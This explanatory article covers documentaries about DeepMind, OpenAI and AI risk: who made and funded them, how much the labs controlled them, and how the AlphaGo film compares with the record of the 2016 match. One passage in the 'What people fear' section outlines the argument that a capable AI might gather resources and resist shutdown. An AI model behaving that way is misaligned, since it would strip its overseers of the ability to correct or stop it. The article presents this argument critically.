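# Documentary films about DeepMind, OpenAI and AI risk

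## The films and the events they record

Since 2016, documentary film-makers have recorded artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories at work, mainly DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, and interviewed people who fear where that work may lead. Their films range from *AlphaGo* (2017), about a DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, to *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* (2026), in which a founder of the field warns against the technology he helped to build.

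Film-makers' access to the laboratories varied widely. Before the Go match, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, "reached out to ask if there was a camera crew available", as the producer Gary Krieg recalled in Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*. Adam Bhala Lough wanted to make a biographical film about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and spent months trying to get an interview, according to anlen and Cizek in *The Synthesis*. He never got one, and interviewed an AI imitation of Altman instead. But OpenAI had earlier let a crew follow its engineers for *Artificial Gamer* (2021), and Altman did sit down with the makers of *The AI Doc* (2026).

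A lab can cooperate with a film by providing access, interviews, footage, staff, money or distribution, and it may provide one of these without the others. None of them determines who has editorial control, the right to decide what stays in the finished film. Lough told anlen and Cizek that more and more celebrities now approach documentary-makers themselves and want full control when they do. He was thinking mainly of musicians and athletes, but any film-maker seeking a lab's cooperation might face the same demand.

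### Nine films

The table sorts the films into observational films, which mainly show events that the crew filmed as they happened, and interview films, which mainly show experts speaking to camera, with other footage as illustration. The sorting is rough, since most of these directors did some of both.

| Film | Director | First shown | Length | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaGo* | Greg Kohs | 2017, Tribeca | 90 min | DeepMind's Go program and its match against Lee Sedol | Observational |
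| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Chris Paine | April 2018 | 78 min | Benefits and dangers of AI | Interview |
| *iHuman* | Tonje Hessen Schei | 2019, IDFA | 99 min | Who controls AI, and to what end | Interview, with animation |
| *Artificial Gamer* | Chad Herschberger | October 2021 | 92 min | OpenAI's attempt to beat champions at the video game Dota 2 | Observational, with interviews |
| *The Thinking Game* | Greg Kohs | June 2024, Tribeca | 83 min | Hassabis, DeepMind and its protein research | Observational |
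| *Deepfaking Sam Altman* | Adam Bhala Lough | March 2025, SXSW | 93 or 90 min | The director's pursuit of Altman, and a chatbot in Altman's likeness | Neither |
| *Ghost in the Machine* | Valerie Veatch | January 2026, Sundance | 110 min | The ideas and politics behind the AI boom | Interview (essay film) |
| *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* | Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell | January 2026, Sundance | 104 min | An expectant father's questions about AI | Interview |
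| *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* | Nick Holt | June 2026, Tribeca | 119 or 128 min | The origins of AI, from the people who built it | Interview |

Most of these details come from festival programme entries, such as the Tribeca Festival's *The Thinking Game* and *iHuman* (2019) from IDFA, Amsterdam's documentary festival. For the other films, the missing details come from reviews. Anderson's review, *Artificial Gamer* (2021), gives the date and length of Herschberger's film, and Tallerico's, *The AI Doc* (2026), gives the length of Roher and Tyrell's.

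Sources disagree on the running times of two films. SXSW's 2025 schedule lists *Deepfaking Sam Altman* at 93 minutes, while Quad Cinema lists it at 90 for its New York run in January 2026. The gap is wider for Holt's *AI*, which the Tribeca Festival lists at 119 minutes and the British Council (2026) at 128. Either Holt made two versions or one of the listings is wrong.

The table excludes scripted films such as *Artificial*, a drama about Altman that opens on Christmas Day 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *The first trailer for the Sam Altman biopic is damn creepy*).

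### The laboratories and what they are trying to build

DeepMind is a research laboratory owned by Google. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, co-founded it and still runs it. Google DeepMind describes itself on its website as "committed to solving intelligence", which in practice has meant building programs that learn, at first to play games and later to do scientific work. OpenAI also began with research, including on games, and now sells AI systems to the public. Its best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Since then, the combined market value of seven large technology companies has risen by $12 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). The first four films in the table came out before ChatGPT, when most of their viewers had never talked to a capable AI system, while the other five came out after it, when many viewers had one on their phones.

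DeepMind and OpenAI both want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Science on Screen's synopsis of *The Thinking Game* defines AGI as AI that "matches or surpasses human abilities on a wide range of tasks". An AGI could learn Go, draft a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, all about as well as professionals do, or better. A program that can only play Go is not an AGI, even if it plays better than any person.

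Go has simple rules. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. Yet Ian Hollander wrote in *AlphaGo* (2017), a Tribeca Festival programme note, that expert players and AI researchers had thought computers were at least a decade away from mastering the game.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through enormous numbers of possible moves and scored the resulting positions by rules that its programmers had largely written by hand. That method fails in Go for two reasons. A Go player has roughly 250 legal moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, so there are far too many continuations to search. Go stones also have no fixed value, unlike chess pieces, so nobody could write a good rule for telling who was ahead. Science & Film's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*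 mentions that Kohs uses graphics to explain the number of possible board configurations, about 10^170. DeepMind's researchers overcame both problems with Deep Blue's method by using neural networks, programs whose internal settings adjust as they train on examples. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated which side was winning, so AlphaGo had to search only a small part of the possibilities. In March 2016, in Seoul, it won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

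*The Thinking Game* centres on protein structure prediction, the problem of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids alone. A protein is a chain of these small molecules, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does in the body. Biologists can read the sequence fairly easily, but measuring the shape by experiment can take months or years. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that the problem was a "50-year-old grand challenge". DeepMind's system for it, AlphaFold, learned from structures that experimenters had already measured. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in a contest to predict shapes that were known but not yet public, and many of its predictions came close to the accuracy of experiment. Hassabis and a colleague, John Jumper, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

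### What people fear

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In *Do You Trust This Computer?*, the entrepreneur Elon Musk argues that AI could destroy humanity without being evil, because people might be in its way, according to Roger's Movie Nation's *Documentary Review* (2018).

That remark rests on a longer argument. Developers might build a very capable system whose goal differs slightly from the one they intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody to switch the system off, so a system that plans well might gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever its goal. If it planned better than its developers, they might not be able to stop it. Each of these steps is open to doubt. Developers may prove good at setting goals, or may notice trouble while they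 can still correct it.

Some of the people who take the argument seriously built the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's neural networks, tells Holt in the film that his main mission now is to warn people how dangerous AI could be (quoted in New York Theater's *AI*, 2026). In the same film, Hassabis calls AI the most important technology in human history.

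The film-makers also cover harms other than existential risk. IDFA described *iHuman* as a film about surveillance states, the distortion of truth and biased policing. According to *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026), the harms in *The AI Doc* include suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse and the environmental impact of data centres. These harms are distinct from existential risk, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A death that followed conversations with a chatbot is a real harm, but we can infer very little from it about the odds of extinction.

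### What each type of film can hide

The great advantage of observational filming is that the camera is running before anyone knows how things will turn out. Kohs was in the control room in Seoul while DeepMind's scientists read out their program's predictions, and a later interview could not have captured their expressions. But a director who films events still has to choose whom to follow. At DeepMind, Kohs and Krieg had access to a laboratory with many research projects in progress. They met a team working on proteins, and when they learned that a solution might win a Nobel Prize, they pinned a card with a drawing of a medal to their planning board. They gave it the code name "ABBA" so that nobody, including Hassabis, would guess what they hoped for. The work did win the prize, so the film's audience sees a project that succeeded and cannot judge how typical it was of the laboratory's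 other work.

The director also decides when to stop filming. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that for a long time the crew filmed more head-scratching than anything else. If he had stopped during those years, the film would have been about a problem that was too hard. Subjects can also influence a film without having editorial control. Krieg recalled Hassabis's early advice to "focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it", which both men found attractive as storytellers.

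In Science & Film's *Artificial Gamer*, Herschberger said that OpenAI had given him plenty of access, footage and time with its engineers, and acknowledged that his film was in no way an exposé. The film follows a group of young people attempting something very hard, and does not go far into the company's internal dynamics or the many things happening around it. Such a film can leave viewers with a partial idea of the company even if everything in it is true.

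All three observational films in the table depended on access granted by the laboratory they show, so their tone is hard to interpret. If *AlphaGo* is warm towards DeepMind, the filmmakers may have been grateful for the access, or they may simply have spent weeks beside likeable people under strain.

An interview film needs much less from a laboratory, and its director has more freedom to choose who speaks. Roher and Tyrell's team held preliminary interviews with roughly 140 people for *The AI Doc*, and Roher then interviewed just over 40 experts. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, declined. Viewers cannot know what the other hundred or so would have said, or whether they leaned towards hope or alarm.

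The choice of interviewees can decide which danger a film is about. For *Ghost in the Machine*, Veatch interviewed historians, philosophers, sociologists and journalists, and the film's subjects include the exploitation of people whose labour AI depends on (Sundance, *Ghost in the Machine*, 2026). Five months later, Holt relied on scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who had changed their minds about AI (Weitzman, *AI*, 2026), and his film is about whether AI will save humanity or destroy it. Hassabis appears in four of the nine films.

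The order and length of interviews also matter. Silverstein describes *The AI Doc* as swinging from a speaker who foresees humanity's last mistake to another who finds this the most extraordinary time to be alive. The same two statements in reverse order would probably leave the audience in a different mood. DocPlay lists 27 people in the 78-minute *Do You Trust This Computer?*, an average of less than three minutes each, even before subtracting the time Paine gives to clips from old movies. The Los Angeles Times reviewer found the speakers articulate but short of time to get beyond the basics (*‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case*, 2018).

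*Deepfaking Sam Altman* fits neither type. Quad Cinema bills it as "verité", a near-synonym for observational, and Lough does film events as they unfold. But he caused the main events himself by commissioning the deepfake of Altman that he interviews.

### Memory, danger and promotion

Three questions recur in the history of these films: how far they have shaped the accounts of AI's milestones that people who were not there repeat and accept as fact, how their makers presented danger, and where the films became promotion for the laboratories they show.

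It is hard to tell how much the films shaped people's memory of the events, because the events had audiences of their own. ROCO Films, a distributor of *AlphaGo*, puts the worldwide audience for the Seoul match at over 280 million. Someone who can describe Move 37, the unexpected move in the second game that has become shorthand for machine creativity, may have learned of it from Kohs's film, the live broadcast or a newspaper.

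The Vancouver International Film Festival's programme entry for *The Thinking Game* (2024) compares Hassabis to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and Fortune noted that Altman has inspired the same comparison. The comparison is a warning about the danger of their work, but it is also a large compliment that promotes them.

Production records show who asked for a film, paid for it and released it. This is direct evidence about whether the film is promotional, but it does not establish whether a sponsor ever altered a scene. A critic can compare a film with the historical record to find what the director omitted or rearranged, and so what viewers are likely to misremember. A dialogue list, which transcribes a finished film's speech and on-screen text, allows a reader to check which dangers the speakers raise, in what order, and whether anyone answers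 them. Makers and interviewees can describe choices that leave no trace on screen, though they often do so when they have a film to sell. Kohs and Krieg, for example, gave their account of the medal card in the week that *The Thinking Game* went on sale online. Viewing figures measure how widely a film was seen, but finding out whether it changed what viewers believe requires a study that questions them, preferably before and after they watch.

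## Production records: who asked for, paid for and released the films

*AlphaGo* and *The Thinking Game* have the same director and producer, and both are about DeepMind. The second film grew out of the first. A different team made *Do You Trust This Computer?*, and Elon Musk, one of its interviewees, paid to make it free to watch worldwide. Credits, press announcements and interviews with the makers show a good deal about who started and released these three films, less about who paid for the filming, and almost nothing about who had final cut (editorial control).

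### How *AlphaGo* began

Hassabis's request for a camera crew went to Google Creative Lab, an in-house team that makes advertising and experimental projects for the company. Krieg, who then worked there, knew Kohs from Nike commercials. Kohs had also done jobs for the Creative Lab, so the team already thought of him as "a trusted filmmaker", Krieg told Ain't It Cool News.

Hassabis wanted a record of the tournament. To make it more complete, the Creative Lab people added a trip to London in the weeks beforehand to film "code lock", the point after which the engineers would stop changing the program. By the second day in Seoul, they had decided that they had a feature film. The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, similarly describes an archival recording that became a documentary.

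Hassabis does not seem to have ordered a feature film about a triumph, and could hardly have done so, because nobody knew the result in advance. Science & Film noted that even DeepMind's own scientists express doubts on camera that their program will win. But if AlphaGo had lost badly, the footage would have been awkward for Google, which might well have left it in the archive. Somebody had to decide to turn the recording into a film, and we only know what they decided after a victory.

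In its credits for the film, Moxie Pictures lists itself as the production company and Krieg, Josh Rosen and Kevin Proudfoot as the three producers, but names no funder. Google probably paid for at least the first weeks of filming, since a Google team arranged the crew. It is not public who paid for the edit and the orchestral score, or whether Krieg still worked at Google during the edit. Krieg's employer at that time matters because a producer usually has a say in the edit. The film opened in New York in September 2017. Netflix distributed it, and it is now free on YouTube.

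### The terms of *The Thinking Game*

*There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab* (Cohen, 2026), the Wall Street Journal article behind the Express Tribune's summary, reports that nearly a decade ago Hassabis asked Kohs how he would document the Manhattan Project if he could go back in time. Hassabis had therefore suggested a comparison with the American programme that built the first atomic bombs years before the Vancouver festival compared him to Oppenheimer in 2024. The atomic bomb would probably be a poor model for an advertisement, so he may have been thinking of footage that historians would want. His question also shows how important he thought his laboratory was.

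Kohs remembers the start a little differently. He told Ain't It Cool News that he and Krieg "took up a mission" to keep filming DeepMind's different lines of research after *AlphaGo*. Both accounts may be true, since Kohs may have proposed something DeepMind already wanted.

Cohen also explains why Hassabis was comfortable letting Kohs in. Kohs judges his films by whether they move people ("I want to make goosebumps"), a habit from his ten years at NFL Films, which makes films about American football. There he operated what the crew called the "weasel cam", searching stadiums for emotional moments away from the play. An investigative reporter would have brought different habits to DeepMind, so Hassabis had a large influence on the kind of film that would result by choosing Kohs.

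Kohs and Krieg were allowed to go anywhere in the laboratory, including, according to the Express Tribune, secure areas hidden from some of the staff. Kohs filmed Hassabis on his commute and at home, often alone with him between ten at night and four in the morning. The Express Tribune says the filming ran from 2018 to 2024, while Google says it took five years. The two accounts may differ only because one includes the last months before the premiere.

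Kohs mentioned one firm condition. He and Krieg could not tell any research team what they had heard from another, because the projects were confidential even inside the building. This condition did not by itself restrict what they could put in the film. Still, it would be careless for a company that keeps its own teams apart to let a director publish footage of their meetings without looking at it first, so it seems likely that somebody at DeepMind or Google checked the film for secrets before release, though no public document confirms it. A right to remove secrets is much narrower than final cut, but an outsider could not tell from the film whether a scene was removed because it showed unpublished research or because it was embarrassing.

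Hassabis advised the filmmakers to concentrate on why the researchers were doing the work, not how. The finished film would probably have been light on method even without his advice. By the makers' account, Kohs and Krieg learned enough about proteins to follow the research, then put too much of it into the film. Test audiences couldn't follow the early cuts, so the two had to reduce the science. Hassabis's advice may have mattered more for what replaced it. People who explain why they do their work tend to give their best reasons, and the best reasons for predicting protein structures, such as new medicines, are very good. A film built around "why" gives the laboratory many chances to state its purpose, and the director has to make a special effort to find somebody who doubts it.

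The Express Tribune reports that Google funded the production and kept the copyright. This is a newspaper's summary of another newspaper's reporting, not a contract, but it is specific and fits with what Google later did with the film. The copyright may matter more than the funding. An owner can normally re-edit a film, sell it, give it away or withhold it, unless the owner has signed away some of those powers. A funder with no rights can complain about the film and perhaps refuse to pay for the next one. Directors with enough bargaining power sometimes obtain final cut from the companies that own their films, but it is not publicly known whether Kohs did.

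### From festival to free release

*The Thinking Game* premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June 2024, four months before the scientific work it documents won a Nobel Prize. Some American cinemas showed it through the In Real Life Movie Club, according to Selig Film News. It went on sale to home viewers through Amazon, iTunes and Google on 7 February 2025, and Dartmouth Films brought it to cinemas in the United Kingdom in March.

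Up to this point, the release looked much like any independent documentary's. Then, on 25 November 2025, Google put the whole film on Google DeepMind's YouTube channel for free to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary. Cohen reported in January that the film was nearing 300 million views.

The film became free to watch on DeepMind's YouTube channel nine months after it went on sale. Film-makers who have to earn back their costs rarely do this, but Google could afford to and probably valued the audience more than the rental fees. Google, which reportedly paid for the film and held the copyright, also owns YouTube, so it had become the film's broadcaster too. In its announcement, Google called DeepMind "our AI lab" and praised the award-winning team behind the film, but did not mention any Google funding. Viewers who found the film on DeepMind's channel could guess at a connection, but would have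 found it harder to guess that the laboratory's owner had funded the whole production.

ROCO Films, which also distributes *AlphaGo*, licenses the film for group screenings. The film's YouTube description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, links to ROCO for anyone who wants to show it in a classroom, community or workplace. A film shown in schools may shape public memory for longer than its cinema run would suggest, because teachers are likely to present it as an account of what happened.

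### Across the Pond

Film databases list Across the Pond Productions, Cityspeak Films and Reel As Dirt as the production companies for *The Thinking Game*. Reel As Dirt also worked on *AlphaGo*. Across the Pond Productions appears to be the production arm of Across the Pond, a London creative agency whose history is closely linked to Google's.

By its own account, Across the Pond began inside Google in 2008 and later became independent. Its founder, Julie Cohen, still ran it in January 2019, when *Across The Pond appoints a new creative chief* (Atkins, 2019) listed DeepMind, Google, YouTube and a hotel group among its clients. Kohs was filming at DeepMind by then. The agency has also worked for other technology companies, including Facebook and Expedia, and describes its business as "helping tech brands create a better world".

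Some of that work aims directly at reputation. Across the Pond's *Showing key opinion formers the impact of YouTube on the creative economy* describes a campaign for politicians and journalists, people "who often have skewed perspectives of YouTube". The campaign presented illustrators, opera houses and others who had found audiences and income on the platform, and the agency judged it by whether more opinion formers came to see YouTube as good for the creative economy. This is normal work for such agencies and not improper, and the illustrators and opera houses were presumably real. But *The Thinking Game* resembles the campaign in that it introduces sympathetic people doing valuable work and lets the audience draw conclusions about the company behind them.

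The resemblance deserves little weight because Across the Pond's role in *The Thinking Game* is not public. A production company may shape a film from beginning to end, or it may only hire the crew, buy the insurance and process the invoices. The film's credits list Kohs as director, co-producer and cinematographer, Krieg as producer, and Tom Dore and Jonathan Fildes as executive producers, but not who employed Dore and Fildes. An executive producer often represents whoever is paying. If either man worked for Google or DeepMind during production, the company had someone who could comment on the edit, and the credits would be a better guide to its influence than the agency's history.

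### Musk's free weekend

*Do You Trust This Computer?* premiered in Los Angeles on Thursday 5 April 2018. That night the companies behind it announced that anyone could stream it free from the film's website. "I'm paying for it to be seen to the world for free this weekend," Musk said in a statement that BroadwayWorld printed. The offer was to end at midnight on Saturday, though GeekWire reported that it ran until Sunday. After that, people would have to rent or buy the film.

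Musk therefore paid for the film's distribution. The makers had planned to charge for it online, and his money presumably made up for the sales they lost by giving it away in its opening days. How much he paid is not public.

Musk, who paid for viewers to stream the film, had an interest in its argument. On screen he singles out DeepMind as a danger and proposes that people join their brains to computers to keep up with AI. He had money in Neuralink, a company developing the hardware to do this. He had also co-founded OpenAI, DeepMind's rival, and had left its board only that February.

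None of this shows that he paid for the film itself. Paine's company, Papercut Films, made it in association with Diamond Docs, a documentary company whose co-founders, Mark Monroe and Paul Crowder, wrote and edited the film. The executive producer credit often goes to an outside investor, but here it went to Paine, the director, and Tiffany Asakawa, one of his two producers. Cinetic Media, which announced the film with Papercut, arranges film finance but also sells and distributes films, and the announcements don't show which of these services it provided. The source of the production money is not public.

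One reason to doubt that Musk's payment shaped the content is its timing. In the press release for the premiere, *Artificial Intelligence Documentary Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), Cinetic Media and Papercut Films promised a digital release to follow and mentioned Musk only as one of several speakers. His sponsorship first appears in the announcement made after the premiere, when the film was finished. If he agreed to pay only then, the payment could not have affected the edit. But he might have promised the money earlier, and the producers might have saved the news for the night of the premiere.

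The other reason is Paine's own account of his aims. He said the idea came to him about three years before the premiere, when he plugged his phone into his laptop, saw the question that became the film's title and realised that his answer was no. In his *Director's Statement* of August 2018, he calls autonomous weapons the film's biggest concern and also discusses political advertising, face recognition in China and lost jobs. Musk's best-known lines in the film are about a superintelligent dictator that could never die, and if he had set the agenda, Paine would probably have put that danger first. However, directors do not always describe their films accurately, and the statement came out four months after the release.

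Before his film about AI, Paine made *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011), which presented Tesla, run by Musk, as one of the challengers in a race with two much larger car makers. Kohs had similarly done jobs for Google before he filmed DeepMind. In both cases some trust existed before filming began, which helps a director get an interview but may also make him less inclined to ask hostile questions.

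### Who did what

| | *AlphaGo* | *The Thinking Game* | *Do You Trust This Computer?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who initiated it | Hassabis asked for a record of the match; Krieg, Kohs and colleagues saw a feature film in it | Hassabis or Kohs; their accounts differ | Paine |
| Who paid for production | Not public; Google probably paid for the first filming | Google, which also kept the copyright, according to The Express Tribune | Not public |
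| Who granted access | DeepMind | DeepMind | The interviewees, each for themselves |
| Who controlled the edit | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Who distributed it | Netflix; ROCO Films; later free on YouTube | Dartmouth Films in UK cinemas; Amazon, iTunes and Google for paid streaming; ROCO Films for group screenings; then Google DeepMind, free on YouTube | The film's own website, free for one weekend at Musk's expense; ROCO Films for education and some foreign sales |

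ROCO Films appears in all three columns because it also represents the educational and international rights to *Do You Trust This Computer?*. It therefore offers schools two films that are favourable to DeepMind and one in which Musk warns against it, so a film's message can't be reliably inferred from its distributor.

The row for the edit matters most for judging whether a film is promotional, but it has the least information. In their interview with Ain't It Cool News, Kohs and Krieg discussed access, secrecy, test audiences and Hassabis's advice, but did not say who approved the finished film. This omission doesn't prove whether they had full independence. Film-makers who have it often advertise it, but they may not think to mention it in a friendly conversation about a release.

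### From money to content

There is reasonable evidence that Google paid for *The Thinking Game* and that the film flatters Google. Even the Express Tribune, which defends the film, calls it "undeniably flattering". This does not establish that Google made it flattering. The records show that Google had the means to influence the film through its money, its ownership and its control of the building, but they contain no example of a scene that Google asked Kohs to change.

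Google and DeepMind could still have a considerable effect on the film without ever sending a note to the editor. They chose a director whose earlier work they knew. His film *AlphaGo* cemented the laboratory's trust in him, according to the Express Tribune, and the second film followed. A director in that position can see without being told that a sympathetic film led to more access. There does not seem to be a director who made an unsympathetic film about DeepMind from the inside and was not asked back, so we cannot make that comparison.

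DeepMind's staff may also have been restricted in what they could say. In November 2026, employees at its London offices complained that legally binding agreements stopped them from speaking openly about the company, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. The disputed clauses restrict criticism for life, according to Radar Digital. Google replied that it does not enforce the clauses against people who have left, and that recent recruits sign a revised contract. It is not public whether any of the researchers in *The Thinking Game* had signed such a clause, or whether the company relaxed it for the film. If they had signed, Kohs could have controlled the edit completely and still recorded no criticism, because the people he was filming were not free to offer any.

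The films offer some evidence of independence from the company. *The Thinking Game* includes setbacks and disappointment, and *AlphaGo* includes the scientists' doubts. A company that wanted only praise might have asked Kohs to take these out. A sceptic could say this is weak evidence, since a victory is more exciting after a defeat, in advertising as well as in film. Admitting that a problem was hard also does a laboratory little harm once it has solved the problem. Stronger evidence would be a scene that still embarrasses the company today, such as one in which a researcher argues that the work should slow down and wins the argument.

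The makers' best reply is that nobody gets such footage without cooperation. The Science & Film reviewer thought that *AlphaGo* mentioned ethics only in passing and made little effort to leave the conference rooms, but still found it "amazing that he is there". Directors who lacked a laboratory's help had to make different films. According to anlen and Cizek, Lough had to interview a chatbot in place of Altman, and Veatch paid for *Ghost in the Machine* herself and made it largely from Zoom calls. Because Veatch owed the laboratories nothing, she could say what she liked about them, but she could not show the protein team at work. Historians will want a friendly record of the AlphaFold project if the alternative is no record.

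This reply justifies the access well but Google's funding less well, because a laboratory can admit a director whom somebody else is paying. A broadcaster could have funded Kohs, with the same clearance and secrecy rules, and Google would not then have owned the copyright. The makers might answer that no broadcaster would have paid for six years of filming, mostly of people puzzling over problems, on a project that might have come to nothing. If they are right, as they may well be, the film could not have been made without Google's money, which makes the missing contract more important. We would learn more about the film's independence from a clause on who had to approve the final version than from the rest of the production record.

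## AlphaGo compared with the record of the 2016 match

A Go match leaves an unusually complete record. Anyone can replay the 1,033 moves that Lee Sedol and AlphaGo played in Seoul, and DeepMind published a technical paper before the match and a statement just after it. The film *AlphaGo* is accurate when checked against that record. Kohs reports the results correctly and explains the science fairly. But he leaves out two earlier games that the program lost and the size of the computer it ran on, and he gives Move 37 more weight than at least one professional did at the time.

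Each of the five games ended when the losing side resigned.

| Game | Date (2016) | AlphaGo's colour | Moves | Winner | What the film dwells on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | White | 186 | AlphaGo | Lee's face after AlphaGo invades his territory |
| 2 | 10 March | Black | 211 | AlphaGo | Move 37 |
| 3 | 12 March | White | 176 | AlphaGo | Lee's apology to his supporters |
| 4 | 13 March | Black | 180 | Lee | Move 78 and the confusion in the control room |
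| 5 | 15 March | White | 280 | AlphaGo | The engineers' fear that the program is misplaying |

### The closed match with Fan Hui

In October 2015 DeepMind invited Fan Hui, the European Go champion, to its London offices, and only later explained that it wanted him to play a program. Fan lost 5–0. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine transcript of the film, includes a DeepMind employee's recollection that Fan went out alone for about an hour during the match and came back completely changed.

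Kohs's crew first came to London a few weeks before the Seoul match, so they cannot have filmed these games. A speaker in the film says the two sides had agreed to record them, and the footage presumably came from DeepMind. Most of the emotion in this part of the film comes from what Fan and DeepMind's staff remembered afterwards.

DeepMind's technical paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues, 2016), also reports five informal games against Fan with less thinking time, two of which Fan won. In the film, Fan says that AlphaGo won every game, which is true only of the formal match. A viewer would not learn from this that a player far below Lee's level could sometimes beat the program in faster games.

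The omission also makes Lee look more arrogant than he was. Before the match he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, which was wrong but reasonable given what DeepMind had let him see. He had seen the program's games against Fan, but they were five months old, and experts had found clear errors in them. In a video call that Kohs includes, Lee asks how much stronger the program has become since then, and Hassabis replies that he can't say too much.

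### Preparation in London

After his defeat, Fan became an adviser to DeepMind, played AlphaGo day after day to look for faults, and found a big one. An engineer explains in the film that the program understands most positions extremely well but has "tricky lumps of knowledge" that it understands very poorly. There it could be "completely delusional" and treat a lost group of stones as safe. The team could not predict when this would happen. With the match approaching, they stopped changing the code, knowing they had not fixed the problem.

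Companies rarely let anyone film a conversation like this, and this one is good evidence that DeepMind was not sure of winning. Another speaker mentions a recent test game that AlphaGo lost in a way that would have looked extremely foolish in public.

The film's account of the departure for Seoul is less faithful. Two engineers put version 18 of the program on a laptop, pack it in a briefcase and fly out. The researcher Brenden Lake, reviewing the film for MIT Technology Review, called this theatrics, because AlphaGo had needed 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors to play Fan. In Seoul it ran on Google's cloud service, on machines in the United States. DeepMind said that it used about as much computing power against Lee as against Fan, while *The Economist* reported 50% more. By either account, Lee faced far more computing power than a laptop could provide, so the briefcase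 scene makes the contest look more equal than it was.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Kohs explains the program with a clip from the live broadcast of game two, in which a DeepMind researcher describes the network that proposes moves, the network that judges positions and the search. The explanation is correct but omits some of what a viewer needs to understand the number that made Move 37 famous.

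*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), notes from a lecturer at Cornell University, describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained the proposing network on about 30 million moves by strong human players on an online Go server. The network learned to estimate how likely such a player was to choose each move in any position. On its own, it won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program. DeepMind then made a second version play against earlier copies of itself and adjusted it after each win or loss. After more than a million games, this version beat Pachi 85% of the time. It then played another 30 million games against itself, which DeepMind used to train the judging network to predict the winner from a single position.

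During a match AlphaGo used the first version, the imitator of human players, to suggest moves. It ran many trial continuations from the current position. At each step of a trial it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the trials that have gone through that move. P is the imitating network's estimate of the probability that a human would play it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When a trial reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the judging network's score with the result of quickly playing the game out to the end. After the last trial, it played the move it had tried most often.

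The bonus u makes the program look first at moves that people would play, but its effect fades with repeated trials. Suppose P is 0.1 for an ordinary move and 0.0001 for a strange one. The ordinary move starts with a bonus a thousand times larger, but after 999 trials its bonus has shrunk to 0.1 / 1,000, which equals the bonus of the untried strange move. The search can therefore try a strange move late, and if the trials go well, the move's high Q keeps the search returning to it.

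### Move 37

The film shows the events around move 37 of game two accurately and in the right order. Lee left the board to smoke, and while he was away AlphaGo placed the game's thirty-seventh stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of his. Professionals learn to avoid that spot so early in a game. Kohs cuts between the startled commentators and the empty chair, then shows Lee returning to find the stone. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes.

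Kohs then adds Lee's comment that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until he saw this move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Lee speaks in the past tense, so this is probably a later reflection rather than what he was thinking during the game. After the game, he publicly called AlphaGo's overall play nearly perfect.

An engineer says in the film that he looked inside AlphaGo afterwards and found a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human would have played the move. As Dean explains, this figure came from the network that imitates human players. It is the P in the formula and estimates how often strong players on one Go server would choose that move in that position, not how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it. The figure is best read as "almost never", because checking it by counting would take tens of thousands of games that had reached a similar position.

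The number shows that AlphaGo was not copying people when it chose Move 37. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that the trials must have given the move a very high value to overcome such a low P. The quick playouts also relied on human patterns, so Bailey attributes the high value to the judging network, which had learned from games the program played against itself. This supports the engineer's remark in the film that AlphaGo "went beyond its human guide". Whether the choice was "creative" depends on whether creativity requires intention.

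The film's account of how much the move mattered is less well supported. One speaker says that the game turned on its axis at that moment, and Hassabis later called it the critical move. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game at the time, found the move rare and intriguing but called Lee's answer "exquisite". He thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards, and he called only moves 151, 157 and 159 "brilliant". Those came more than a hundred moves later and would be much harder to explain to an audience that does not play Go.

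### Move 78

By game four, Lee had already lost the match. Fan remarks in the film that Lee had been trying to understand AlphaGo and had not yet played in his own way. In this game, Lee let AlphaGo build a large territory in the centre, then wedged a stone into it with move 78. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances did not drop at first, but then it fell sharply, and the program began to play moves that made the commentators laugh.

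Kohs's access matters most here, because the broadcast audience could see only that AlphaGo was playing badly. The film shows the engineers in the control room watching the estimate drop, asking one another whether something has broken, and finding that everything looks normal. One of them describes a sinking feeling mixed with relief for Lee.

Afterwards the team looks up the probability that the imitating network had assigned to Lee's move and finds that it was 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. In its statement after the match, which History of Information reposted, DeepMind rounded this to 1 in 10,000, the same figure it gave for AlphaGo's Move 37. Lee found a move that the network rated at least as unlikely as AlphaGo's, so a rating of 1 in 10,000 cannot mean that a move is beyond human players. The film includes both figures, but nobody in it draws this conclusion.

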